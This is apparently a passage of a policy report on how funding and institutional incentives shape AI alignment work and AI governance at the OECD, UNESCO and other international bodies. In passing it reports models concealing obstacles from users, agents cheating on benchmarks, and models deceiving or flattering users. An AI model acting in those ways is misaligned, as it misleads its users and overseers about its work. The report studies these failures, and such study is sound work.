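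There is also no agreed measure of alignment as a whole, so governments can't set a target for it as they can for hospital waiting times. Baig and colleagues point out that some safety research forecasts the risks of systems that don't exist yet, and that to detect deception, researchers must work out what a model believes and intends. Even the available tests can give conflicting results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers what the company calls blocker deception, in which a model fails to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that prevented it from doing its work. The new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, but they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. There is no accepted way to weigh these results against each other and decide whether the new models are better aligned.

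### How often experts agree

Sponsors who can't judge research themselves normally ask experts. In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues tried to measure how well this works for AI safety. They started with 93 proposals by researchers at Anthropic, the UK institute and Redwood Research, a non-profit. They used an AI model to work out questions that could have prompted these proposals, and to write 135 new proposals in response to those questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it with a partner and could revise their scores.

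Before discussing the proposals with a partner, researchers agreed about which of two was better 53 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. After the discussions, agreement between researchers in different pairs was no higher, at 49 per cent. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for judgements that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. It reached 68 per cent for these judgements, but they made up only 65 of the 353 comparisons.

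For their final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which one proposal had scored at least two points more than the other, and they limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, for which they estimate that other experts would pick the same proposal 77 per cent of the time. A more conventional calculation gives 83 per cent but covers only 50 pairs. The best AI model, Fable 5, scored 60 per cent, and nearly all the others were close to chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, when the two proposals answered different questions.

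These figures probably understate how well a good funding panel would do. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and sometimes judged work outside their speciality. All the proposals came from the same AI model, which may have made them hard to tell apart. Of the disagreements Baig and colleagues analysed, 17 per cent arose because somebody misread the text and 9 per cent because somebody didn't know of earlier work. A panel with more time could settle many of these.

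In 23 per cent of cases, the researchers disagreed because they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. In another 21 per cent, they gave different weight to a proposal's importance, originality and chances of success. More reading won't necessarily resolve these disagreements, and agreement wouldn't prove that the experts were right. A minister who asks two qualified people whether an alignment project deserves another three years of funding may well get different answers. The number of models tested is much easier to agree on, so a cautious minister has a reason to use it even if everyone knows it is a poor guide.

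### What a score makes possible

Some alignment problems can be measured, and progress on them can be quick. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures with public benchmarks, including deception and sycophancy (the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

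The score was the percentage of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed. The best methods' scores ranged from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The leading methods also improved results for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, allowing up to eight hours for each. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers 20 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The comparison favours the agents because, as Chen and colleagues note, the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But a good measure makes it possible to score 150 attempts in two days, which nobody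 can do with a problem that has no score.

*TASTE* and this study set different tasks, so measurement can't explain the whole difference between their results. *TasteVal* (2026) is a closer comparison with *TASTE*, because it also tests research judgement but scores it against the results of experiments. The best AI model did better than the human experts on *TasteVal*.

Benchmarks also create a multitask problem. When Chen and colleagues let agents work towards a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so they used three to five benchmarks for each alignment failure. The later version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that even these are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

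Displacement can also happen within alignment research, even if its total budget stays the same. A director who needs results before the next spending review could move researchers from studying how to supervise superhuman systems to reducing sycophancy, where progress is easier to measure. The work on sycophancy might be excellent, but fewer people would be working on the harder problem.

### Automation and the supply of researchers

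Until recently, time spent on measurable alignment work usually left less time for other research, because, as Wen and colleagues describe, the field has far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. AI agents could ease the shortage of researchers. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that if AI takes over tasks with a clear numerical score, people will be free to study threats, design new measures and interpret surprising results. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150.

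Lower costs alone don't guarantee this outcome. Suppose that, in the earlier example, agents halve testing's own cost from t₁²/2 to t₁²/4, but senior researchers still have to choose the tests and check the results, so γ stays at 0.5. Even with no outside reward, the institute now does 2 units of testing instead of 0.67, and hard research falls from 0.67 to zero because every test still takes some of the researchers' time. If the agents can also do most of the choosing and checking, and γ falls to 0.1, hard research rises to 0.82.

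The amount of human checking therefore matters more than the price of the agents. Much of the checking can be automated for failures with good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to inspect the agents' code and excluded 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs for cheating, such as training a model on imitations of the benchmark questions. For problems without a reliable score, human experts, whose time is already scarce, must do the checking.

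## How international secretariats follow their most powerful members

Most of the theories so far describe an agency that answers to one government, but the members of an international organisation often want different things. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether the staff of these organisations carry out the wishes of the strongest members or pursue their own aims. A study of 630,500 job advertisements supports a position in between, in which senior officials enter new subjects on their own initiative but pick ones that their most powerful member already cares about. The evidence for this is weaker on AI than the headline figure suggests.

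### State control or staff autonomy

Many scholars treat an international organisation as an instrument of its strongest members. States create it for a purpose, pay for it, influence who leads it and can use other organisations instead, so its staff have little reason to start work that nobody requested. Qi Liu's *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* places Hawkins and colleagues' *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006) and Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) in this tradition. If this view is right, we should expect a secretariat to begin work on AI after powerful members have ordered it or paid for it.

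In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Barnett and Finnemore objected that such theories explained why states create organisations but paid little attention to how the organisations then behave. Many organisations stray from the efficient purposes that theorists had in mind. Building on Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, Barnett and Finnemore argued that these bodies have much more power than most scholars had recognised, and that the features of bureaucracy that make them powerful can also make them work badly. On this view, the wishes of powerful members wouldn't settle whether a secretariat works on AI. It might take up AI because its experts see the subject as part of their field, or ignore it because its procedures have no place for it.

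Liu, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks the staff do take the initiative, but that one state sets the direction. This "major principal" is the member whose support matters most for the organisation's money, leadership and survival. Officials want secure careers and work that matters. Both depend on keeping the major principal's attention, because it can always take a problem to another organisation, an informal group of governments or a bilateral deal. Wilson's agencies could sometimes refuse work because they had few rivals, but a secretariat with many rivals has more reason to take up whatever issue its most important member is talking about.

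If the argument is right, a secretariat will move into a new problem when its major principal cares about it. If the major principal is indifferent, the secretariat will stay where it is, even if other members are keen. And when the major principal loses interest, the secretariat will retreat, even if the problem is as serious as before.

### Measuring work through job advertisements

Mandates hardly change, so they are little help in testing this. Researchers who code the formal scope of the World Health Organization and UNESCO find it almost constant over decades. Liu instead measured operational scope, using job advertisements that 234 international organisations posted between 2007 and early 2024. Most of the advertisements came from the UN's own recruitment site and three commercial or specialist job sites. The UN, with its departments counted together, posted 36 per cent of the advertisements,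 and the UN Development Programme posted another 13 per cent.

Job advertisements can describe in one place work that may otherwise be scattered across loan contracts and annual reports, or missing from them. In 2024, for example, the Asian Development Bank, which was founded to reduce poverty, advertised for an agricultural economist to support "climate-smart agri-food system transformation" and to help countries adapt to climate change.

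Liu labelled 3,106 of the advertisements by hand and used most of them to train RoBERTa, a language model that had already learned the general patterns of English. The model assigns each advertisement to one or more of 27 categories: 25 policy areas, AI, and administrative support. It learns, for example, to distinguish a job running welfare programmes from one that merely mentions staff benefits. Among the advertisements held back for testing, all those the model labelled as AI were about AI, but it found only 73 per cent of the AI jobs.

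A job that covers three policy areas counts as one-third of each, however much of the advertisement each one takes up. An organisation's "job focus" is the average of these shares across all the jobs it advertises in a quarter, leaving out administration. A focus of 18 per cent on transport could mean that 18 per cent of new staff work only on transport, or that all of them spend 18 per cent of their time on it.

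Job advertisements have an advantage over annual reports as evidence, because organisations write annual reports partly to impress their members. Personnel officers told Liu that misleading advertisements attract the wrong candidates, and that member states approve the number of posts but rarely read the advertisements. The advertisements also change quickly with events. For example, mentions of Ukraine jumped as soon as Russia invaded in 2022.

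But job advertisements show only what managers want new staff to do, so they miss changes such as a director moving five education specialists to AI. Liu answers that contracts in these organisations are fairly short, so new hires soon become representative of the whole staff. He shows that at the Asian Development Bank, the focus of all employees lagged only slightly behind that of new posts. This is less reassuring for bodies with more permanent staff.

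### What changed after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI quickly became a pressing issue for governments. If Liu's theory is right, organisations should have responded differently depending on their major principal. The study treats the member with the largest economy as the major principal and checks whether that state mentioned AI more often in its speeches to the UN General Assembly.

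This gives two groups of organisations that AI could plausibly affect: 48 whose leading state raised its attention to AI and 73 whose leading state did not. A control group of 24 organisations has mandates far from the subject, such as the African Union's bureau for animal resources and the UN programme on HIV/AIDS. Liu then compares each of the first two groups with the controls, using a method called difference-in-differences:

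Yᵢₖₜ = α + β(Treatedᵢ × Postₜ) + γᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₖₜ is the share of organisation i's job focus that goes to subject k in quarter t. Treatedᵢ is 1 for an organisation in the group under study and 0 for a control. Postₜ is 1 after ChatGPT's release and 0 before it, so their product is 1 only for a treated organisation after the release. The key number is therefore the coefficient β (beta), which is the extra change in the treated group. The constant α sets a baseline. γᵢ removes permanent differences between organisations, such as a space agency's constant need for engineers, and δₜ removes anything that affects all of them in the same quarter, such as a general rise in digital hiring. εᵢₜ is the variation left unexplained.

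In an invented example, the treated organisations go from 10 to 36 per cent and the controls from 8 to 10 per cent. The treated group rises by 26 points and the controls by 2, so β is 24 points. The method assumes that without ChatGPT both groups would have changed by the same amount.

The actual estimate was close to this. Organisations whose leading state had raised its attention to AI shifted about 23.7 percentage points of their job focus to AI and telecommunications, and the others showed no significant change. The shift was greater where the leading state's economy was much larger than those of the next few largest members. The size of that economy relative to the whole membership made little difference, which fits the idea that a handful of states run most organisations.

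According to Liu's October 2025 draft of the same paper, European Union countries and Britain were keen on international AI governance, and they belong to many organisations in which the United States is the dominant member. Those organisations did not significantly expand into AI. Support from some members apparently wasn't enough without the most powerful one.

An increase of this size would leave less room for other work. Staff numbers in UN organisations grow by about 3 per cent a year. Suppose an organisation advertises 100 jobs a year, five of them digital. If the digital share rises by 23.7 percentage points and total jobs by 3 per cent, about 30 of the next year's 103 jobs are digital, and the number of other jobs falls from 95 to 73. Liu concludes that expansion is at least partly a reallocation from older subjects.

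### How much the AI result can bear

The 23.7 points combine AI with telecommunications, a category that also covers the internet and postal services. Liu merged the two because the model had found so few AI jobs. Across all organisations, AI alone made up well under 1 per cent of job focus, even after ChatGPT's release. The expanding organisations seem to have hired many more people for digital policy of some kind, but only a few of the new jobs can have been explicitly about AI.

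The study was also meant to exclude organisations that already focused on the subject, since they cannot expand into it. Yet the expanding group includes the EU's cybersecurity agency and the EU agency that runs large police and border databases. The ITU itself is in the group that did not expand. If the two EU agencies hired heavily in 2023, they were doing more of their usual work. Some of the controls are also doubtful. The study treats the UN Institute for Disarmament Research as far from AI, but Liu's October draft includes it in a chart of organisations working on AI before ChatGPT. A control that also expanded would make the estimated effect too small.

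A bigger problem is that nearly all of the 48 expanding organisations are European, and most are EU agencies or bodies closely tied to the EU, such as the European Central Bank and the European Medicines Agency. Having a leading state that cares about AI is therefore almost the same as being European. A new EU law on data or digital services could give dozens of these agencies extra work at once, and their staff would then be following instructions rather than anticipating them. Liu shows that the result holds when the European Commission is excluded, and that agencies of a similar legal type elsewhere did not expand, but neither check rules out a common cause within Europe.

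American, Chinese and Indonesian speeches all mentioned AI, but Liu made exceptions to the speech rule and counted all three countries as not prioritising international AI governance. The United States preferred decentralised rules and voluntary standards, Indonesia stressed redistribution to poorer countries, and China accepted governance only through the UN. These descriptions of policy are reasonable, but the United States has the largest economy in most global organisations, so the judgement about that one country determines which group most of them fall into. The reasoning about China is also odd, because a state that wants all AI governance to go through the UN gives UN agencies a good reason to expand. Liu's robustness checks remove some postings, leave out the UN or change the control group, but they keep these exceptions.

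The estimate is less precise than it looks. As a check, Liu measured the jump in the expanding group without any controls. It came to 27.8, 21.4 or 10.7 points, depending on which quarters were included, with standard errors of 17.6, 11.9 and 8.9 points. All three are in the expected direction, but none is statistically significant in an ordinary two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The treated and control groups showed no significant difference in the four quarters before ChatGPT, as the method requires. But those estimates are so uncertain that their chart runs from minus 100 to plus 100 points, and a large earlier difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

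Liu stopped collecting advertisements in March 2024, about 16 months after ChatGPT's release, which also left little time for a response to appear. For these reasons, the study is fair evidence that European organisations hired for more digital work in 2023, but much weaker evidence that they did so because of their leading states' priorities.

### Expansion and retreat on climate

Climate change provides a second, less heavily European test of the theory. The 2015 negotiations for the Paris Agreement pushed climate up the agenda of some governments more than others. Organisations whose leading state had become more interested in climate advertised more climate jobs. Most of these jobs were at middle or senior level and on medium- or long-term contracts, which suggests that the hiring was more than symbolic. The other organisations did not change significantly.

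It is hard to say how large the increase was. In an October draft, Liu estimated it at about 55 percentage points in a group of only six organisations. The January 2026 version, with 43 organisations, gives about 14 points in one sentence and a 27.5 per cent increase in climate work in another. The version on Liu's website gives only the 27.5 per cent figure. Liu compares the 43 organisations with just four controls. According to Liu's website, the paper has won two prizes from the Midwest Political Science Association and is under review, so the figures may change again.

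Donald Trump won the American presidential election in November 2016 after promising more fossil fuels and fewer environmental rules. The climate hadn't changed, so a fall in climate hiring at American-led organisations would be hard to explain by need. In the following year, the climate focus of US-led development bodies fell by about 26 percentage points compared with organisations led by other states. Across all US-led organisations, the fall was 8.6 points and not statistically significant.

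The evidence of retreat comes from only 11 organizations, including the World Bank, the IMF and the OECD. Treating the member with the largest economy as the leader is also a problem here, because it makes the United States the leading state of the Asian Development Bank, which Liu elsewhere describes as a channel for Japanese policy. Still, the result can't come from a law or a budget cycle peculiar to Europe, and the change came soon after a change of government, in the direction the theory predicts.

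If secretariats behave like this, their work on a subject is only as stable as one country's interest in it. A ten-year research programme would have to survive at least two American presidential elections, while a report or conference can be finished before the next election.

### Who moves first

A powerful state could produce the same pattern by paying for it. If governments were steering secretariats with earmarked money, that money should arrive before the new work. Liu tested this by combining the job data with 342,812 records of earmarked contributions that Reinsberg and colleagues had compiled. Ninety organisations appear in both datasets. The test covers climate rather than AI because most earmarked money goes to development work.

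More climate money in one year did not predict more climate hiring one, two or three years later. This was true of both money promised and money paid, whether measured as an amount or as a share of all contributions. In the only significant result, a 10-point rise in the share of contributions paid out for climate went with a fall of about 0.8 points in climate focus the following year. Charts in Liu's October draft show hiring rising before earmarked money at eight organisations, including the World Bank and the African Development Bank, though the draft notes that this did not happen everywhere.

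This counts against the simplest story, in which donors buy new work and secretariats deliver it, but it doesn't show that money is unimportant to officials. An official who hopes to attract a donor next year has reason to hire now, and a government can promise support privately long before it signs anything. States also influence the regular budget and the choice of leaders, neither of which appears in data on earmarked contributions. A secretariat that wants to grow may enter a subject early to raise funds, which would fit Niskanen's account of officials promoting demand for their agencies' output.

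Liu also interviewed 14 people, about half of them in senior posts, with experience of 11 organisations. They mostly attributed expansion to senior managers, especially those in strategy, fundraising and external relations. A former senior official at the IMF said its leaders "always need to be relevant". At the International Labour Organization, a department head was enthusiastic about climate work because "that is where the future lies, not these labor issues". World Bank staff could explore their own interests, but managers judged their proposals by what major shareholders wanted and then lobbied for support.

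The clearest case is the Caribbean Development Bank, where staff and many members wanted more projects with private companies. Canada, which Liu treats as the bank's leading state, wasn't interested, and supporters of the idea struggled to get it onto the agenda. Canada did care about gender equality, and the bank's work on that grew.

Secretariat officials sometimes misread their most powerful member or disregard what it says. The Biden administration wanted international action on climate, but in 2023 one of its Treasury officials complained that "the IMF should not be experts on climate issues". American officials also repeatedly warned the International Labour Organization against climate work unrelated to labour, and they resisted the IMF leadership's attempt to work on vaccines. A state can care about a problem and still want another body to handle it. In these cases, the secretariats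 seem to have paid more attention to which subjects interested Washington than to what Washington wanted them to do.

According to the IMF interview, new climate economists were "blocking the hiring pipeline", and the organisation was no longer hiring traditional macroeconomists. This is one insider's view, and macroeconomics isn't hard research in the sense that alignment work is. But it suggests one way a new subject could displace the original one. An organisation with a nearly fixed number of posts could fill them with specialists in a fashionable subject and not replace specialists in the original subject when they leave.

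The fourteen interviewees can't represent 234 organisations, and senior officials may overstate their own part in events. None of the interviewees came from the OECD, UNESCO or the ITU.

### The OECD, UNESCO and the ITU in the data

Liu places all three of these organisations in the group that did not significantly expand into AI and telecommunications. The finding is an average for 73 organisations, any one of which could have changed a great deal, so it isn't evidence that these three left AI alone.

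The method tests for a jump after November 2022, but organisations that had already built up their AI work could continue it without producing one. The OECD and UNESCO already had their AI Recommendations by then, and Liu's October draft includes both in its chart of organisations working on AI before ChatGPT. For the ITU, whose main business is telecommunications, more work on AI might hardly change the combined share, because a telecommunications engineer whose job shifted to AI standards would count the same before and after.

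The theory's prediction for UNESCO also depends on which state counts as the major principal. In the October draft, Liu identified that state from an organisation's headquarters, voting shares and largest donor, which placed Paris-based UNESCO in the group predicted to expand. The later rule, based on the largest economy, moved it to the group not predicted to expand. The overall estimate barely changed, from about 25 to 23.7 points, which is reassuring for the study as a whole. But an organisation with a French host, a Chinese contributor and an intermittent American member may not have a single major principal in any useful sense. Liu acknowledges that several states can share this role and leaves the question to later research.

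Education has been part of UNESCO's core mandate since its foundation, and that has not formally changed. In its job advertisements, however, the focus on education has declined, and UNESCO has hired for substantial work on health and telecommunications. The data come from about 7,100 advertisements, few enough that the quarterly figures fluctuate, but the general direction matches what outside observers had already noticed. A body with a mandate for AI safety could likewise shift its hiring towards other work while its formal mandate stays the same.

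### Whether the new work was hard or easy

The job data have one category for AI, so a specialist who designs tests for deceptive models and the organiser of a ministerial conference on AI ethics would both count as AI staff. If an organisation replaced the first with the second, its measured focus on AI wouldn't change. The seniority of the climate hires is also weak evidence that they do technical work, since senior staff organise conferences too.

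The theory suggests that officials want the leading state to notice what they do, which favours work whose value an outsider can see. Liu's study doesn't measure whether officials chose such work, however, and a leading state's attention isn't the same as a preference for it. A government could become interested in AI because it fears losing control of advanced systems, and a secretariat that followed it might then hire alignment researchers.

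One or two people could check whether secretariats moved towards easier work as AI became popular. The data contain so few AI jobs that they could read every advertisement and record what each employee was supposed to do: run experiments, write standards, advise governments, manage a project or arrange events. They could also record the required qualifications, because an organisation that wants original technical research will normally ask for people who have done some. They could then compare the mix of jobs before and after ChatGPT. This would miss research that secretariats paid universities to do, and someone hired as a researcher may not have time for research.

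## How outside funding shapes AI work at the OECD and UNESCO

Liu found no sign that earmarked money arrived before secretariats began hiring for climate work. But donors who follow a secretariat into a new subject can still influence what it does there. Donors who want visible results will tend to fund reports and toolkits, leaving open-ended research to rely on whatever money remains. Much of the AI work at the OECD and UNESCO consists of reports and toolkits, but member states asked for a good deal of it, and they did not set up either secretariat to do laboratory research.

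### Dues and earmarked money

An organisation's members pay dues into a common pool and decide together how to spend it, so a government that pays a tenth of the dues can't direct a tenth of the work. Officials use the term "core funding" for dues and for voluntary contributions without conditions.

Earmarked money gives a single donor much more say. A ministry negotiates directly with the secretariat, and their agreement names a theme, country or project. The ministry usually expects reports written to its own requirements. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2023), in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?*, point out that donors can choose among organisations, so one that disappoints a ministry may lose the next grant to a rival.

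Graham (2024) reports in *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* that donors earmarked 61 per cent of the UN's $60 billion budget in 2021. The governing bodies in which every country has a vote don't directly control that money. The practice goes back to the 1960s, when the Netherlands and Sweden offered contributions for specific purposes and the UN changed its rules to accept them. Both governments liked the UN and wanted it to do more, and they didn't intend to take decisions away from the other members.

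The OECD relies more on dues. Its 2019 budget was €386 million, and voluntary contributions added about half that amount, according to the OECD's *Secretary-General's Report to Ministers 2019* (2019). All members share the cost of a little over half of the budget, and most of the rest covers programmes that members can choose whether to join. In 2024 the OECD charged Estonia €1.9 million for the shared part and €37,091 for an optional programme, the Centre for Educational Research and Innovation, according to a copy of the bill, *Advances on Assessed Contributions* (2024). Optional dues are a compromise between shared dues and voluntary contributions, because a government chooses the subject it pays for but still shares control of the work. The education centre later produced the OECD's most ambitious attempt to measure what AI can do.

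### Why donors prefer results they can count

Governments have to justify their spending to parliaments, auditors and evaluators. Core funding makes this difficult because it pools donors' money, as Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) explain in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*. A ministry that earmarks its contribution can point to a result as something it paid for.

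Suppose a ministry gives an organisation €400,000 for two years of work on AI. If the money pays for a report on one country's AI policy, the official in charge knows roughly what it will contain and when it will appear, and can invite the minister to the launch. Training courses, toolkits and online observatories also give the official something to count, such as people trained, governments using the toolkit or visitors to the site. If the money pays for research on whether AI models hide their abilities, the organisation may finish the two years with a method that doesn't work and a request for three more years. The research may have been the better use of the money, but the official will find it harder to defend. This is another case of the multitask problem, in which the donor rewards measurable work.

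Earmarking also affects how staff work. In 2016 the World Health Organization prepared 2,301 interim and 699 final reports for individual donors, about eight a day. A review of UN Women, the UN agency for gender equality, linked its reliance on earmarked funds to heavy use of short-term appointments. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya, who cite both examples, add that earmarked money for development tends to support shorter projects than core funding does. Staff on short contracts have little reason to begin research that will take several years.

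A donor that wanted difficult research could also use earmarking to protect it. The agreement could reserve money for work on deceptive models, so the other members couldn't divert it to a conference. Heinzel and colleagues note that donors sometimes use earmarked projects to try new and risky approaches. Earmarking makes an organisation more responsive to its donors, so its effect on hard research depends on what those donors want and how long they will wait for results.

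### What happens to organisations that rely on earmarks

Reinsberg and Siauwijaya tested whether earmarking makes organisations work less well, using 64 assessments that a network of donor governments made of 32 development organisations between 2009 and 2021. They looked separately at how well an organisation manages itself and whether its work achieves useful and lasting results. An increase of one standard deviation in earmarked funding (a standard deviation measures how much the organisations typically differ) went with a fall of more than a third of a standard deviation in the management score, but had no clear effect on results.

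Donors might also earmark money because they already distrust a badly managed organisation, which would produce the same pattern. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya tried to rule this out by predicting each organisation's exposure to earmarking from its similarity to others in the same sector. They still found the relationship, but with weaker statistical support.

Heinzel and colleagues studied 7,571 projects, most of them run by the World Bank. The Bank's earmarked projects cost about 1.5 times as much to supervise as its core-funded ones, and evaluators rated the Bank's own performance on them about 0.07 points lower on a six-point scale. The gap grew to more than 0.45 points when the researchers used a statistical method meant to allow for donors' pet projects, though they acknowledge that so large a difference between the estimates might raise doubts about the method. Of the four other organisations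 in the study, only the African Development Bank performed significantly worse on earmarked projects. The effect also disappeared when the researchers looked at whether projects had achieved their aims.

Both studies found that earmarking makes organisations more expensive or harder to run, but neither found clear harm to results or compared difficult projects with easy ones. It is plausible that earmarking draws staff towards work that can be counted, but the support for this comes from case studies and reasoning about incentives. An AI research programme may also be more vulnerable than a road or school project, because nobody can specify its results in advance.

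A donor who pays for a toolkit takes nothing away from research if earmarked money adds to core funding rather than replacing it. Heinzel and colleagues found that core contributions to development organisations stayed fairly level between 1990 and 2020, while earmarked money grew from almost nothing to about half of the total, which suggests that it was mostly an addition. But Graham argues that donors first gave earmarked money as a supplement to core funding and later as a substitute for it. UN members agreed in 2018 to provide more core funding, but its share of voluntary contributions has fallen since.

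Aid donors' core contributions to the UN system fell by 27 per cent in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development. An organisation with plenty of core funding can accept a grant for a toolkit and still pay for research that no donor wants, but after a cut that large it may no longer be able to pay for that research.

### How the OECD's AI programme grew

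The OECD held its first forum on AI in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. In 2018 and early 2019, a group of experts worked on the principles that became the Recommendation on AI, and the G20 drew its own principles from them in June 2019. The OECD secretariat could not have adopted the Recommendation on its own, though its staff may well have promoted the subject.

The policy observatory followed in 2020. The European Commission became a partner at the launch, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI policy observatory and announces co-operation with EU*, and it contributes to the database of national AI policies. The OECD explains that a Slovenian research institute supplies live statistics and that companies such as LinkedIn and GitHub provide other data. This approach covers a large subject inexpensively, and it needs people who can organise information more than people who can run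 experiments. A technical paper by the OECD (2026) sets out an index that tracks how far each country has put the Recommendation into practice.

*Moving beyond competition*, by Turobov, Coyle and Harding, counts 363 policy documents on AI from the OECD between 2016 and March 2024, and 63 from the UN. The figures come from each organisation's own catalogue, so the gap may partly reflect how they classify and publish documents, but it also suggests that the OECD finds written policy analysis easy to produce. Governments also request this analysis. When three German ministries evaluated their national AI strategy in 2023 and 2024, they invited the OECD to compare Germany with other countries, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*.

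The Global Partnership on AI, which brings governments together with outside experts, also began in 2020 and merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024. The partnership had struggled with funding, and the merger gave it access to members' dues as well as project money, according to the EA Crux Project's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, a wiki entry and not a strong source. The merger also brought a neighbouring body inside the OECD, which Downs would have expected a secretariat to welcome. An associate from outside the OECD pays €20,500 a year to take part, according to the OECD. Ten such fees would bring in €205,000, which might pay for a couple of policy analysts but not for a team that tests advanced models.

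The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, asked for the Hiroshima reporting framework, but it is less clear who paid for it. Companies that develop advanced AI can volunteer reports on how they manage its risks, and the OECD publishes the framework on its site. An article there, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, presents the software company Salesforce's view that the framework gives transparent companies a commercial advantage. That could encourage more companies to report. But the reports contain companies' own descriptions of their safety work, and readers can't use them to check whether a model behaves as its developer says.

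The incidents monitor relies on news reports, so a model that deceives its operators without anyone noticing will never appear in it.

Some of the OECD's other work comes closer to the hard questions. With the UK institute, it organised a panel on risk thresholds, the points at which an advanced model becomes too dangerous to handle in the usual way. It also held a public consultation on them, according to *Projects*, a contributor's list of work at the observatory. Thresholds are useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed one, and a panel can't solve that problem without new tests. In July 2026 the OECD's site carried an essay by the law and policy specialist Lee Tiedrich (2026), *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, which warns that current tests often fail to predict how AI performs in real use. The essay gives Tiedrich's opinion, not the OECD's.

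### The OECD's attempt to measure AI capabilities

The OECD's best candidate for hard research is its AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025 after five years of development. They compare AI with people in nine areas, including language, creativity, social interaction and handling objects. More than 50 outside experts took part.

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists described five levels of difficulty for each ability. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as finding information with a search engine, and level 5 covers everything people can do in that area. The experts then looked for the highest level at which AI performs reliably, using existing tests and competitions where they could and their own judgement otherwise. Another 25 researchers reviewed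 the results. The OECD reports that the experts placed current systems between levels 2 and 3.

This work does address a hard evaluation problem. AI can do well on a test without having the broader ability the test is meant to measure, and to write the scales, experts have to say what that ability consists of. But the project mostly interprets other people's tests, which are scarcest for social interaction, creativity and the higher levels of every scale. The indicators also measure what AI can do, not how it tends to behave. A government couldn't tell from a high score for social interaction whether a system would use that ability to mislead its users.

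The ratings date from November 2024, so they were seven months old when published and describe systems two years older than GPT-6.2 Astra. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, regular surveys of experts and, eventually, its own testing programme for abilities that nobody measures properly. The tests would be the hardest part and come last, with a workshop in 2026 and development starting in 2027.

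Around February 2026, the team named two priorities for the year in the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*. It planned to keep the ratings up to date and connect them to the tasks and skills that jobs require, but did not list new tests as a priority. This only weakly supports the suspicion that staff put useful, presentable work ahead of difficult work. The team was writing for a European network focused on AI adoption, whose members would naturally care more about jobs. It is also reasonable to find out which tests are missing before building them.

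The source of the money explains the interest in jobs at least as well. The OECD acknowledges that the education centre's governing board encouraged the project and that the German labour ministry supported its wider programme. An education centre and a labour ministry have good reasons to ask which skills AI will replace. An OECD (2026) paper has already used the indicators to measure how exposed different occupations are. If a national security ministry had paid, the team might have spent more time on deception or hacking.

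Earmarked funding can also support long projects. The programme that receives the German money began in 2020 and was still contributing to the indicators five years later. The research was fairly difficult, and nobody could have known at the start whether the scales would work, but the donor funded it patiently because it wanted the answer.

There is little reason to think alignment research lost anything as a result. The OECD had no alignment laboratory to take staff from, and a labour ministry would probably not have spent the money on one. The outside experts may have given up time for other research, but they spent it on evaluation. The OECD can more fairly be criticised for describing its indicators as a way for governments to verify developers' claims independently, when the indicators still depend heavily on published tests and expert opinion. A minister who took that description literally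 might see less need to pay for new tests.

The capability indicators have also been used less visibly than the simpler products. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report that drew on OECD work. The OECD's list of the contributions the panel referred to consists of the index, the incidents monitor, the observatory and the Global Partnership. It does not include the capability indicators. A director who wanted to show members that the OECD mattered would have reason to mention the listed work first.

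### How UNESCO entered bioethics

In one well-documented case, UNESCO staff took up bioethics, the ethics of medicine and the life sciences, though members had not given them the subject. No UN agency had a mandate for it, the political scientist Annabelle Littoz-Monnet says in the Graduate Institute's interview *International Bureaucracy in Bioethics* (2020). Littoz-Monnet (2017) adds that UNESCO had no relevant expertise and that the subject was closer to the work of other organisations.

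UNESCO's work on bioethics began at the top, with Federico Mayor, a biochemist who became Director-General in the 1980s. He worried that research on the human genome would turn it into a commercial product. UNESCO's constitution mentions human rights, so officials presented bioethics as a human rights issue. In 1993 UNESCO created a 36-member expert committee to work out how an international agreement could protect the genome. Littoz-Monnet's *International bureaucracies’ competence creep into bioethics* shows that UNESCO's staff and the committee worked closely together. The Director-General chose the committee's members from governments' nominations and prepared its agenda in consultation with its leaders.

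The committee consisted mostly of scientists and doctors, with some lawyers and very few ethics specialists. Several members were Nobel laureates. A UNESCO official told Littoz-Monnet that the committee's standing made an international text possible even though member states had shown little interest in one. UNESCO adopted its declaration on the human genome in 1997 and two more declarations in 2003 and 2005.

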